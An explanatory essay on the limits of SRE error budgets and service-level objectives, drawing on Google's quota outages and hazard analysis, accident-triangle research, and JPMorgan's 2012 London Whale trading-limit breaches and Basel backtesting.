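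Scott would fix the simple web example by checking whether the data is right. But Narayan Desai, who is responsible for the reliability of Google Cloud's data analysis products, calls correctness "a fiendishly hard problem" in Google's *Rethinking SLOs*. A company that stores files can check that the same bits come back, but when a customer runs a complicated query on a large dataset, often the only way to know the right answer is to run the same system that may be wrong. Desai's colleagues had discussed running important calculations on two separate versions of the software but had not tried it.

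Executives can also undermine a target by setting it too high. In *Reliability Engineering Mindset* (Majors and Ewerlöf, 2025), Alex Ewerlöf, an engineer at Volvo Cars, recalls a chief technology officer who wanted 99.999% availability for a video streaming app, which allows at most 26 seconds of downtime a month. User research showed that people would tolerate about two hours a month, which is a target of roughly 99.7%. Under the executive's target, the service would have been over budget nearly all the time, and its engineers would have had to ignore the freeze rule or stop releasing features.

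Google's SREs regard an executive sponsor as essential, but Scott expects theater when senior people impose the targets themselves. The two views are compatible if the people who build and run a service choose its target and an executive then holds them to it. Google describes its own practice in roughly this way, but it is harder to arrange at a company whose executives want SLOs more than its engineers do.

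Scott advises companies to ask, before they introduce an SLO, what will happen when they miss it. If a company already moves engineers to a failing service without much fuss, an SLO can help it judge how serious the failure is. If it usually responds with stress and blame, the SLO is more likely to be just for show. The advice is sensible, but it implies that SLOs work best at companies that already take reliability seriously. If Scott is right, the specialists who would gain most from an enforceable target, those whose warnings are ignored, are the least likely to get one that works.

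### Services that don't fit the assumptions

Desai (2019) raised a more basic objection in the conference talk *The Map Is Not the Territory*, and it applies even when everybody measures honestly. Desai argued that SLOs depend on simplifying assumptions about how services behave. These assumptions often fail for complex modern services, and teams that follow the usual rules can make bad decisions.

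One assumption is that all requests matter equally. Google developed SLOs for products such as Search and Gmail, which have so many users that it could only manage reliability in aggregate. Cloud customers build businesses on Google's services and each expects those services to work. Desai remarks that no customer wants to be in the error budget. Suppose a cloud service receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks and has a target of 99.9%. One customer sends 1,000 of the requests and all of them fail, while everyone else's succeed. The service has met its target exactly, so developers may keep launching, even though the service didn't work for this customer during those four weeks.

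Another assumption is that a target stays appropriate after engineers set it. They often base speed targets on recent performance. In Desai's example, a service completes 99.99% of requests within 500 milliseconds, of which its storage system takes 300. If the storage becomes 30% faster, the same requests should take a little over 400 milliseconds. The service could later slow back down to 500 milliseconds without missing its target, and annoy customers who had got used to the faster speed.

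Engineers can deal with both problems by setting more targets, for particular customers and types of request, but then there are too many to manage. Desai knows of a service inside Google with about 250,000 SLOs. If it met each of them 99.9% of the time, it would still be missing about 250 at any moment. A rule that stopped launches whenever the service missed an SLO would stop them permanently. Somebody therefore has to decide which misses matter, and developers can dispute that decision.

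Desai adds that engineers have good reasons to loosen their targets. Many companies page an engineer whenever a service misses an SLO, and with even a few hundred SLOs the pages would be unbearable. A looser target reduces the number of pages, but it also gives developers a larger error budget. If a company uses the same SLO for alerts and freezes, changing it for one purpose changes it for the other, so Desai recommends using each SLO to answer a single narrow question.

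In the longer run, Desai would like to replace SLOs with statistical models of how a service normally behaves. Engineers would look for events that are unlikely under the model, because these tend to be the ones that surprise customers. Such a model might detect problems better than a fixed target, but it would make a freeze harder to enforce. People would have more to argue about afterwards with a model that changes with the service than with a limit of 1,000 failed requests, which a product manager can understand and accept in advance.

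Desai's criticism applies most strongly to complex services sold to other businesses. Desai thinks SLOs work better for errors than for speed, and a simple target may still be adequate for a website with millions of similar users. This could partly explain why Treynor Sloss, looking back on Google's early products, is much more confident about error budgets than Desai, who works on Google's cloud.

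### Budgets as a basis for discussion

Some supporters of SLOs accept much of this criticism but reply that an error budget doesn't need to stop anything automatically. Alex Hidalgo, who now works for Nobl9, regrets how much Google's books emphasized the choice between features and reliability. On Google's podcast, he points out that reliability is itself a feature, and that a team running software written by others has no feature releases to stop. He would use error budgets to have better discussions and make better decisions.

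The teams Hidalgo found most successful looked at their SLOs in a weekly meeting. If a service was using its budget for no obvious reason, they asked someone to investigate over the following week. Brian Singer, a co-founder of Nobl9, gives the example of a customer whose programs kept restarting. Each restart used too little of the error budget to justify an investigation. When the restarts became more frequent, the budget showed that the problem was now worth an engineer's time.

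Singer also says that some companies hear about the freeze, decide they could never enforce one, and give up on SLOs. If so, insisting on a freeze may leave them without any SLOs. Hidalgo and Singer have an interest in this argument, because Nobl9 can sell more software if companies that won't stop launches still want SLOs. But they have also seen many more companies through their work than the few in the case studies, and their advice resembles what Evernote did.

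In the conversation with Ewerlöf and Charity Majors, a co-founder of the monitoring company Honeycomb, Majors describes SLOs as a way for engineers to push back against managers who micromanage them. She thinks managers should leave a team alone while it meets its targets. When it misses them, the team takes engineers off planned features, because both sides agreed to this "when we were sober". Releases can continue, but no one has to argue again about whether reliability deserves more time.

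The difference matters for a specialist team's leverage, meaning its ability to change what a product team does without having to persuade it each time. In Hidalgo's version, SREs still have to persuade the product team. The error budget helps by giving them a regular occasion to raise problems and a measure that product managers have already accepted. This was enough to get a database redesigned at Evernote. But product managers could also agree that the figures were bad and launch anyway.

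In Majors's version, SREs keep some leverage without a freeze because the consequence is fixed in advance. Hilton and colleagues' proposal to split engineers' time equally works the same way. But specialists who give up the freeze lose control over the default. Under Thurgood's policy, launches stop unless the product team obtains an exception, whereas if the budget only prompts a discussion, they continue unless the specialists can find somebody willing to stop them.

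Singer says teams very often have some responsibility for SLOs but no actual authority. A discussion may be the most they can get, and it can work well when the product team also suffers from the failures. Evernote's leaders had good reason to listen because repeated outages frustrated users and put subscriptions at risk. Specialists would have a harder time persuading leaders if the failures mainly hurt people who were not customers.

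## Google's 2021 quota outage and the losses a budget does not control

An error budget counts failures that users have already experienced, so a team that relies on one expects to see small failures before larger ones. In 2021 Google had a major outage that no small failures preceded. The fault behind it was present for weeks, but the affected service ran normally during that time, so the fault used none of the service's error budget.

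### How the outage developed

Treynor Sloss and his colleague Tim Falzone describe the outage in *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (2024), an article for USENIX, an association of computing professionals. Google sets quotas on the computing resources that many of its internal programs may use. To avoid waste, an automatic tool called a rightsizer compares each program's quota with its actual use, and reduces the quota if the program consistently needs less. In 2021 the process went wrong in five steps:

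1. The rightsizer received incorrect data about a critical service, showing that it used far less than it really did.
2. The rightsizer calculated a new quota that was much too small for the service.
3. As a precaution, the quota system held the reduction for several weeks, so that somebody could step in if it was wrong.
4. Nobody received any notice that a reduction was pending.
5. The reduction took effect, and the service no longer had the resources it needed.

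An error budget could have registered only the last step. Until then the service had its full quota, so the pending cut caused no failed requests or alerts. Under Google's rule, developers could therefore keep launching. Even if SREs had frozen launches for another reason, the cut might well have gone ahead, because it was a routine action by a tool that was already running.

A separate SLO for the rightsizer would not have helped much either. If it had measured how reliably the tool set each quota to the level it had calculated, the rightsizer would have met the target, because it worked as designed but with a wrong number.

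The story closely resembles a better-documented outage on 14 December 2020, which took down Gmail and YouTube (Bergen and Grant, 2020, *Google blames Gmail, YouTube outage on error in user ID system*, Bloomberg). In October 2020, Google had registered the service that identifies its users with a new quota system, but parts of the old system stayed in place and reported the service's usage as zero. According to Google's explanation, quoted by SecurityWeek, a grace period delayed the effect, and the safety checks on quota changes did not cover a reported load of zero. When the grace period ended, the automatic system cut the quota and users could not log in for 47 minutes, according to IT World Canada. Falzone and Treynor Sloss do not name the service in their example, so they may be describing a second outage of the same kind or giving the wrong year for this one.

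### Hazard states and unsafe control actions

Google's SREs responded to such failures by adopting STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a safety engineering method that Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed in the early 2000s. Leveson treats an accident as a failure of control, in which the people and programs responsible for a system failed to keep it within safe limits. This can happen even when every component works as designed. Engineers more often explain an outage as a chain of events and look for a link they can break, for example by adding a test or a spare server.

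Control in this sense requires a goal, a way to act on the system, a model of how the system behaves, and information about its current state. In the quota outage, engineers had time to act during the waiting period but no information showing that they needed to.

STAMP's most useful idea for this case is the hazard state, a condition of a whole system that leads to a loss once circumstances turn bad. Falzone and Treynor Sloss give as examples a bug that has not yet been triggered, an alert that reaches nobody, and a server too small for the traffic a popular new feature might bring. A system can stay in a hazard state for weeks before any loss, and engineers who detect it in that time can make the system safe again. Google's quota system entered a hazard state as soon as the harmful quota cut was pending.

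Google looks for hazard states in advance using STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a procedure based on STAMP. Engineers first draw the system as a set of control loops, showing which parts give instructions and what information comes back to them. They then ask how each instruction could be unsafe. Leveson's method allows only four answers, which the table illustrates using the quota system. The second example comes from Falzone and Treynor Sloss, and the others are hypothetical.

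| Type of unsafe control action | Example in the quota system |
|---|---|
| A necessary action does not happen | Nobody cancels a reduction that is wrong |
| An action is incorrect or inadequate | The rightsizer cuts a quota below what the service needs |
| An action comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The rightsizer cuts a quota just before a predictable rise in traffic |
| An action stops too soon or continues too long | The waiting period ends before anyone has checked the reduction |

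Engineers turn each unsafe action into a safety requirement. Here, the rightsizer must not reduce a quota below what the service currently needs. Engineers then look for ways the system could break that requirement. The rightsizer might make a mistake, or it might receive wrong information or none. Its instruction might never reach the quota system, or the quota system might carry it out incorrectly.

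Google's engineers had worked hard on the rightsizer's calculations but understood much less about the usage data behind them, which came from several collectors through complicated code. The analysis led them to that data. Most of the resulting repairs were in parts of the system that had seemed unrelated to the rightsizer, and none changed the rightsizer's SLO or error budget.

This is weaker evidence for STPA if Google's engineers did the analysis after the outage, because they would have known where to look. Falzone and Treynor Sloss leave the order unclear. They also report that analyses of other complex Google systems, each taking a few weeks of engineers' time, found hundreds of scenarios that could cause problems, and that engineers dealt with these before they led to an outage. But the article doesn't estimate how many would otherwise have led to one. Google is more cautious on its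 own page about STAMP than the article is, and describes itself as "exploring" the model.

An automatic quota change caused another outage in June 2025, when an invalid change spread around the world and made Google Cloud reject customers' requests, according to a Google statement reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*. Most regions recovered within two hours. Google then froze the system involved. In its incident report, which the booking company Ventrata reposted, Google promised to change the design so that a failed quota check would let requests through and new data would spread gradually instead of reaching every region at once. One outage is weak evidence about whether STPA works, since STPA may have prevented others. But Google's response does show that a freeze can still be useful after a rare failure, because it prevents other changes to the system while engineers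 redesign it.

### Losses with a budget of zero

Falzone and Treynor Sloss also argue that frequency is the wrong thing to limit for some losses. They write that Google's products now have "error budgets of zero" for losses that must never occur, such as privacy breaches, data loss and regulatory violations. In their view, error budgets worked well when most of Google's products were simple web services that did not need to keep data between requests.

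Treynor Sloss had earlier exempted pacemakers and anti-lock brakes from his case against 100% targets, for example in *Tenets of SRE* (2017). Google made neither, so the exception did not affect its SREs at the time. By 2024 he was holding parts of Google's own products to the same standard as pacemakers and brakes. His original argument does not cover these losses anyway, because a user can't undo a leak of private messages by trying again.

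If the SLO is 100%, the usual formula gives an error budget of zero, which doesn't serve most of the purposes of an error budget. Developers have no reason to save because they have nothing to spend. The burn rate can't be calculated, since that would mean dividing by zero. Every launch, however reckless, is within the budget until the first breach exceeds it. In practice a zero budget prohibits any breach, and the people enforcing it need some other way to tell whether a launch is likely to cause one.

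Engineers also cannot reduce the chance of a privacy breach to zero while the service is running. Somebody still has to decide how much protection is enough. Developers may think the specialists want too much, and error budgets were meant to settle that kind of argument in advance.

### Heinrich's triangle and the link between small and large failures

Nearly four years before Falzone and Treynor Sloss's article, the software engineer Lorin Hochstein questioned whether error budgets help prevent large outages. *Error budgets and the legacy of Herbert Heinrich* (Hochstein, 2021) argues that reducing large incidents matters most because they cost companies far more than small ones. But an error budget mostly provides information about small incidents. Near misses don't affect it, and a large incident exceeds the budget before anyone can use it as a guide. Managing a service by its budget therefore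 protects against large outages only if they have something in common with small ones.

Hochstein traces this assumption to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers Insurance Company and studied thousands of workplace accidents in the 1920s. In a 1931 book, Heinrich reported that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. Safety managers drew these figures as a triangle and took them to mean that preventing small accidents would prevent serious ones too.

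Hochstein counters this with four examples from a book by the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. The best known is Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig that had gone six years without an injury when it exploded in 2010. Another comes from a study of the Finnish construction industry, where there were fewer fatal accidents when the overall accident rate was higher. The other two, about American airlines and British construction companies, are weaker evidence than they first appear.

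In the airline study, *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety*, Barnett and Wang (2000) compared major American airlines' rates of non-fatal incidents and accidents with the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would be killed, using data from January 1990 to March 1996. If small events predicted large ones, the correlation should have been positive. It was −0.10 for minor incidents and −0.34 for serious non-fatal accidents, so airlines with more of these events tended to have a slightly lower risk of passenger death.

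These are weak correlations from a small group. Even with 30 airlines, a correlation of −0.34 would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the United States had far fewer airlines of that size. Barnett and Wang warn that a single crash can triple an airline's measured risk. They compared the seven largest long-established airlines over ten years and found that the differences in their fatality records could be due to chance. If the airlines were about equally safe, nothing could have predicted which would have the worst record, and the lack of a positive correlation is only weak evidence against Heinrich.

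Their industry-wide figures are more of a problem for his theory. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, the rate of reported incidents and accidents at major American airlines doubled, while the risk of death fell by two-thirds. Airlines may simply have become better at reporting, but then an official who judged safety by the number of reports would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Sherratt and Dainty's *UK construction safety* (2017) compared large construction companies that had a zero-accident policy with others that did not. Neucom's *Observations on Zero Harm, and the Management of Health & Safety* (2020) reports that the nine companies with the policy had four deaths and 214 serious injuries over four years, while the other eleven had no deaths and 135 serious injuries. Adjusted for turnover, there were about seven deaths and serious injuries per £1 billion at the companies with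 the policy and about six at the others.

Neucom, which investigates industrial accidents and favours zero policies, objects that Sherratt and Dainty classified companies by their websites and did not check what happened on building sites. It attributes three of the four deaths to one company, Laing O'Rourke, and argues that the company had not really put its policy into practice. Moving Laing O'Rourke to the other group would leave one death among companies with a zero policy and three among those without.

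The companies with more deaths also had more serious injuries, so the study hardly contradicts Heinrich. It is more relevant to budgets of zero, because it suggests that announcing a target of zero may not reduce serious accidents. The difference between six and seven is too small to show that such a target does harm.

The best evidence for Heinrich's view comes from mining. In *Heinrich Revisited*, Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020) examined data from 27,466 American mines between 2000 and 2012, including 668 fatal accidents. They tested whether the number of lesser events at a mine in one year predicted a fatal accident there the next year. They also calculated the results adjusted for hours worked, because large mines have more accidents of every kind.

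| One more event of this kind in a year | Increase in the chance of a fatal accident the next year | Increase after adjusting for hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 8% | 2% |
| Injury needing medical treatment but no time off | 19% | About 1%, not significant |
| Injury causing lost or restricted working days | 10% | About 1%, not significant |
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 times as likely | 37% |

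The adjustment removes most of the effect, though Moore and colleagues caution that it may hide real effects, because hours worked also influence the number of minor injuries. They treat the two sets of results as upper and lower limits. Near misses and disabling injuries predict deaths in both sets, while ordinary injuries may not predict them.

This makes sense given what each category contains. American mines must report only certain near misses, such as roof falls, explosions and failures of hoisting equipment, all of which could easily have killed someone. About a third of ordinary injuries happened while workers were handling materials, which was not among the ten most common causes of death. Vehicles and other haulage equipment caused 29% of deaths but only 6–10% of ordinary injuries.

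*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018), the longer study behind these results, found that whether the data formed a triangle depended on the definition of severity. Nobody can check Heinrich's own ratio, because the original data no longer exist. Research published by the American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP) found that less serious injuries were more common than serious ones, but the ratio varied from company to company.

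Hochstein therefore seems right that small failures in general are a poor guide to large ones, but the mining data suggest that some kinds are informative. An error budget leaves out the most promising kind, near misses, because a near miss in software causes no failed requests and so uses up no budget. Thousands of brief, harmless errors may use up a lot. The pending quota cut of 2021 was a near miss for several weeks, and would have remained one if somebody had noticed it in time. Software may differ from mining, and nobody seems to have done a comparable study of outages.

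Hochstein would rather have engineers follow up "signals", such as a near miss that affected no customers or an offhand remark in a chat channel. This might have caught the quota cut if an engineer had come across it. However, a signal does not oblige anyone to act. Developers on Hochstein's team run their own software and can decide to make it more robust. Hochstein accepts that error budgets may help where developers and operators are separate, as they are for SREs. An SRE with only a worrying signal has to persuade the product team to act on it.

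### Long outages, short outages and twenty years of budget

Niall Murphy, who co-edited Google's 2016 book on SRE and later led reliability work for Microsoft's cloud, accepts much more of the original idea. In *What SRE Could Be*, Murphy (2022) credits SLOs with making companies decide how much reliability they want and which errors they can ignore, and strongly prefers them to what came before. But Murphy notes that an ignored error may contribute to a later outage, and that SLOs provide no way to decide which ignored errors to fix first.

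Murphy's main complaint about the arithmetic is that it treats one outage of 100 minutes the same as a hundred outages of one minute. Either would use 231% of a 30-day budget at 99.9%, if the service failed completely each time. The difference matters to users, who can try again after a minute but may miss a deadline if the outage lasts 100 minutes.

Google had already developed a measure that deals with part of this problem. *Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works for products such as Gmail and Google Drive. Google first estimates how long the service was up or down for each active user, based on whether that user's requests succeeded. This stops the heaviest users from dominating the figures. In one group of users, the most active 1% had generated 62% of all requests and similar events. Google then finds the worst minute, hour, day and so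 on within the month or quarter.

Applied to Murphy's example, with the short outages spread evenly over 30 days, the method gives these results:

| Length of period | Worst availability with one 100-minute outage | Worst availability with a hundred one-minute outages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 0% | 98.3% |
| 1 day | 93.1% | 99.7% |
| 30 days | 99.8% | 99.8% |

An error budget based on the last row alone would treat the two services alike. A company could set a separate target for the worst hour, which only the long outage would exceed. Hauer and colleagues found this difference between two Google products with identical availability over a month. Most of one product's downtime came from a single four-hour episode, while most of the other's came from a steady series of short ones.

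The measure still counts only what users have experienced. Hauer and colleagues add that Google's teams find the causes of brief outages and fix them "before they trigger larger incidents". Hochstein doubts this link between brief outages and larger incidents, and Hauer and colleagues offer no evidence on how often a brief outage would have led to a larger one.

Murphy has seen a service use up its error budget for the next twenty years and thinks nobody really knows how a team should respond. With a 99.99% target, an outage of about 17.5 hours would do this. If the company had to make up for the whole outage before launching again, it would release nothing new for two decades. With a rolling period of four weeks, as in Thurgood's example policy, the outage would drop out of the calculation after four weeks and launches could resume.

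A complete outage of only five minutes exceeds a four-week budget at 99.99%, which is about four minutes. Under Thurgood's policy, that outage and one 210 times as long both lead to a freeze of about four weeks. Once a service is over its limit, further failures add little to the penalty. The policy therefore gives a product team a good reason to avoid small overspends but no additional reason to avoid a catastrophe, apart from the harm to the business. Murphy suggests that companies might adopt SLOs without error budgets until somebody has a better answer.

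### What defenders can reply

Defenders of error budgets can answer that SREs never meant them to control every danger. They were built for the frequent, recoverable failures of large websites, and Google has always used other methods alongside them. In *Tenets of SRE*, Treynor Sloss argues that postmortems are especially valuable for incidents that set off no alert, because such incidents probably reveal a gap in the monitoring. Falzone and Treynor Sloss present STPA as a successor to methods that helped Google a great deal, and they don't suggest that Google stop using SLOs for ordinary errors.

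Error budgets may also prevent some large outages indirectly, because they encourage gradual releases, which limit the damage from a faulty change even when nobody can predict the fault. Google's plan after June 2025 to spread quota data gradually relies on the same idea.

This is a fair defence of error budgets as one tool among several, but SREs still lack leverage over the failures that matter most. They can freeze launches when a service exceeds its budget, but when STPA reveals a hazard, Google handles the repairs through its normal planning process, where engineers weigh them against all their other possible work. A healthy budget can even weaken the specialists' case, since Google treats it as evidence that developers are judging their risks well.

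### Putting a limit on time in a hazard state

One way to give SREs that leverage would be to budget the time a system spends in a hazard state. Falzone and Treynor Sloss don't propose this, but their account of the quota outage shows how it might work. Suppose Google had agreed that a critical service could spend no more than 24 hours a quarter with a large quota cut pending without an engineer's approval. The rule would have blocked the cut after the first day, several weeks before it did any harm. As with an error budget, both sides would have accepted the limit beforehand, and SREs would not need to show that an outage was likely.

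The rule would only have worked if somebody had thought of that hazard and arranged to detect it. That person could have messaged the service's engineers about the pending cut, which would have been easier than using a budget. There was also no good reason to tolerate an unapproved cut for 24 hours. A time limit is more useful for hazards that a company can't avoid completely, such as running a database without its backup copy while engineers repair the backup. The company accepts some hours of that so that it can do maintenance.

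Such a budget would also be easier to evade. Users notice failed requests and complain, whereas a hazard may be visible only to people who look for it. If finding one uses up the budget and stops a launch, a product team has a reason not to look. Counting only the time after somebody reports the hazard would reduce this temptation, because the team would no longer lose budget for the weeks before it knew. The budget would then be more like a repair deadline, and specialists outside the product team would still need the right to search for hazards themselves.

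The hardest part would be adding up different hazards. An hour without a backup database is probably less dangerous than an hour with a harmful quota cut about to take effect, so an unweighted total of hours would mean little. Each hour would need a weight based on how likely a loss was and how bad it would be. Google could not get those weights by counting past outages, because these events are too rare. Operators of American nuclear plants calculate such weights with models of the whole plant.

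## Trading limits at JPMorgan in 2012

Banks were limiting risks that had not yet caused a loss long before Google had SREs. Traders earn money by taking risks, and a separate risk team measures those risks every day and compares them with limits that senior executives have approved. At JPMorgan Chase, a unit that exceeded a limit had to cut its positions unless the executives who had signed the limit granted an exception. This rule resembles a launch freeze, with risk managers in the role of SREs. In early 2012, one JPMorgan unit exceeded its limits hundreds of times and kept trading, and the bank eventually lost about $6.2 billion.

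### Value at risk

Many trading limits use value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a set of investments will exceed only on rare days. Suppose a trading desk lost more than $10 million on exactly five of the past 100 days. If the future resembles those 100 days, the desk's one-day VaR at the 95% level is $10 million. The figure would be the same whether the desk lost $11 million or $500 million on each of those five days.

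Because VaR is a forecast, a VaR limit can stop a trader before any money is lost, whereas Google's error budget could not stop the pending quota cut in advance. But the forecast comes from a model, and another model may give a different figure for the same investments.

### Four days over the limit

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. It held a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. Late in 2011 the bank's executives wanted the portfolio to tie up less capital. Selling it would have been expensive, so the traders added new positions meant to offset the old ones. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (March 2013), found that the portfolio's net size tripled in three months, from $51 billion to $157 billion. The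 trader who built it, Bruno Iksil, became known as the London Whale because his bets were big enough to move markets, according to a news report reposted in Better Markets' *JPMorgan switches risk model again after whale loss*.

The CIO had a VaR limit of $95 million, and the whole bank had one of $125 million. By 19 January 2012 the bank had been over its limit for four days running, mainly because of the CIO. Risk staff asked Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and John Hogan, the chief risk officer, to raise the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month, and both approved.

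The exception raised the limit by only 12%, for less than two weeks, and the right people signed it. But the request also mentioned that the CIO had developed a new VaR model, which would reduce the unit's figure by about 44%. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a set of slides from the bank's internal inquiry, confirms that the bank raised the limit because it expected the new model to produce a lower VaR. The exception gave the CIO time to change the measurement without requiring the traders to reduce the risk.

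### A model that halved the figure

The trader who supervised the portfolio thought the old model overstated the risk, and he asked a mathematician in the London office to build a better one. The mathematician reported to him and had never built a VaR model. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the task force's final report on a 23 January email in which the trader told the mathematician to keep up the pressure on the staff reviewing the model.

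The reviewers approved the new value-at-risk (VaR) model within days, after little testing. Senate investigators found that it cut the Chief Investment Office's VaR for 27 January from $132 million to $66 million. The office had been $37 million over its own VaR limit and was now $29 million under it, with the same investments.

Part of the reduction was a mistake. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and someone had to copy data from one to the next by hand. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported that an error in one formula lowered the VaR. The formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 1.00% to 1.10%, the intended calculation gave 0.10 ÷ 1.05, or 9.5%. The spreadsheet gave 0.10 ÷ 2.10, or 4.8%. Every movement therefore appeared at half its intended size, and the task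 force thought this had probably made markets look much calmer than they were.

The people closest to the new model wanted a lower VaR and got one, so they had little reason to look for an error. A mistake that doubled the VaR would probably have been found much sooner. The mistake may well have been innocent, and the old model might have been too cautious, which would be a good reason to replace it.

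The CIO also changed how it calculated its losses. It had normally valued its positions at the midpoint between buyers' and sellers' prices, but early in 2012 it began choosing more favourable prices within that range. JPMorgan later added $660 million to the portfolio's losses for the first quarter.

### What the risk managers could have stopped

The CIO also exceeded limits on measures other than VaR. Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of its limits and warning levels between January and April 2012. One limit capped how much the portfolio would lose or gain if the cost of insuring companies' debts changed by a hundredth of a percentage point. The portfolio was at twice this limit in January and more than 11 times over it by mid-April. Another measure, which the bank calculated for its regulators, estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion within a year. One of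 the CIO's senior risk managers thought the numbers looked like "garbage", but the estimate was within about $100 million of the eventual loss.

Under the bank's policy, risk managers could have insisted that the traders shrink the portfolio in January, when the losses were still about $100 million. They could also have refused to let the CIO rely on the new model until it had run alongside the old one for a few months. Instead, they tended to accept the traders' argument that the limits were out of date. That may have been true of some limits, but the bank should have established it before the portfolio exceeded them.

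The task force concluded that the CIO's risk staff did not feel able to ask hard questions or criticise the traders' strategy. The unit had not had its own chief risk officer until that January. The traders could also point to a recent success, since the portfolio had made about $400 million when an American airline went bankrupt. Enforcing the limit would have forced them to sell at a loss immediately. Exceptions are much more tempting with a trading limit than with a launch freeze, because a limit may force a bank to take a certain loss now to avoid a possible one later, while a freeze only delays a product team's gains.

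On 23 March Ina Drew, who ran the CIO, finally told her own traders to stop trading. By then the portfolio was too large to sell quickly, and it kept losing money for months.

On 10 May JPMorgan announced the losses and went back to the old VaR model. This raised the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million, so under the old model the unit would have been over its limit for much of the quarter. The bank kept revising its method, and Better Markets noted that by 2013 it had used at least four models for the portfolio since the previous January.

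Most public information about the risk staff comes from two investigations, one by a JPMorgan task force and one by the Senate. The bank had an interest in what its task force found, and the journalist Gandel (2013) pointed out in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review* that the task force's views on Dimon were "consistent with the conclusions he himself has reached". The Senate investigators had no such interest, but they gave a similar account of the limits and the model, and were harsher about the people involved.

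JPMorgan's board halved Dimon's pay for 2012, from $23 million to $11.5 million. According to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a notice to its shareholders, the board also adopted a recommendation that its risk committee approve the hiring or firing of a chief risk officer. The committee was to receive more systematic reports on model approvals and how managers responded to serious breaches. These changes would make it harder to ignore a risk manager, but they left the decision about each breach inside the bank.

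### The Basel backtesting rule

International banking rules already included a penalty that a chief executive cannot waive. The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors hosted by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), sets standards for how much capital banks must hold against losses. A bank may calculate its trading risk with its own model if its supervisor approves, but it must then compare the model's forecasts with what happened, which is called backtesting.

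The test uses VaR at the 99% level, a loss that the bank should exceed on one day in a hundred. The bank counts its "exceptions", the days on which it lost more than the model's VaR, over 250 trading days, or roughly a year. A correct model should have two or three. The number of exceptions determines a multiplier for the bank's capital requirement. The table gives the current multipliers and the capital a bank would need if its modelled risk were $100 million and no other charges applied. The last column assumes that the model is correct and that daily results are independent.

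| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Capital required | Chance of this result with a correct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 1.50 | $150 million | 89.2% |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 | $170 million | 6.7% |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 | $176 million | 2.7% |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 | $183 million | 1.0% |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 | $188 million | 0.3% |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 | $192 million | 0.08% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | $200 million | 0.025% |

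The chance of a given number of exceptions, *k*, comes from the binomial formula:

P(*k*) = C(250, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250 − *k*)

C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. Adding up the results for five or more exceptions gives 10.8%, so a bank with a good model would still face a higher multiplier about one time in nine. It would reach the red zone about one time in 4,000. The committee chose the boundaries to balance the risk of penalising a good model against that of missing a bad one, according to BIS. Supervisors have some discretion in the amber zone, where the exceptions could come from a good or a bad model. Saudi Arabia's central bank (SAMA), for example, encourages banks to present more information about the model before it acts, according to its *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*.

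Supervisors have applied the rule to JPMorgan. The Risk.net article *JP Morgan’s VAR multiplier increases following Q2 breach* describes a quarter in which the bank's worst daily loss was 122% larger than its VaR. That exception helped push its multiplier to 3.85, on an older scale that ran from 3 to 4. A loss one dollar larger than the VaR would have had the same effect, because the test only counts exceptions. Backtesting still uses VaR, but the committee has since dealt with part of this problem by basing the capital requirement on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, as BIS sets out.

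Backtesting makes it harder to escape a limit by changing the model, because a model that understates risk produces more exceptions. If a bank's daily results follow a bell curve and a new model cuts its VaR in half, losses would exceed the VaR on about 12% of days instead of 1%. That is about 31 exceptions in 250 days, which is far into the red zone.

At that rate, the fifth exception would come after about two months and the tenth after nearly four, and JPMorgan used its faulty model for a little over three months. The rule would also have been less sensitive to the CIO's losses than this example implies, because it tested the whole bank's results, and profits elsewhere can offset one unit's losses. The current standard also tests each trading desk separately. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level can no longer use the bank's own model to calculate its capital.

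The multiplier alone is also too small to deter a bank from understating its risk. A bank that halves its risk figure from $100 million to $50 million and lands in the red zone must hold $50 million × 2.00 = $100 million. With an accurate model in the green zone, it would have to hold $100 million × 1.50 = $150 million. Understating the risk would still save it $50 million in capital, so supervisors also need the power to reject a model or make the bank fix it.

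### Who may change the measure

The CIO's new model had much the same effect as loosening an SLO during a freeze, but it was harder to see. A product team that loosens its target is plainly asking for a larger error budget, whereas the CIO could keep its $95 million limit and present the new model as a technical improvement.

A simple safeguard would have been to adjust the limit along with the model. If a new model halves the VaR of the same investments, the bank can halve the limit too. The CIO's limit would have become $47.5 million, and at $66 million the unit would still have been 39% over it, as before. If the traders believed the old limit was too strict, they could have openly asked for a higher one. A bank could also require a unit to end any breach under the old model before switching to a new one. Risk managers could apply either rule without knowing whether the new model was better.

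Somebody other than the traders would still have to enforce those rules, and JPMorgan's top executives, unlike Google's, had sided with the people who wanted the exception.

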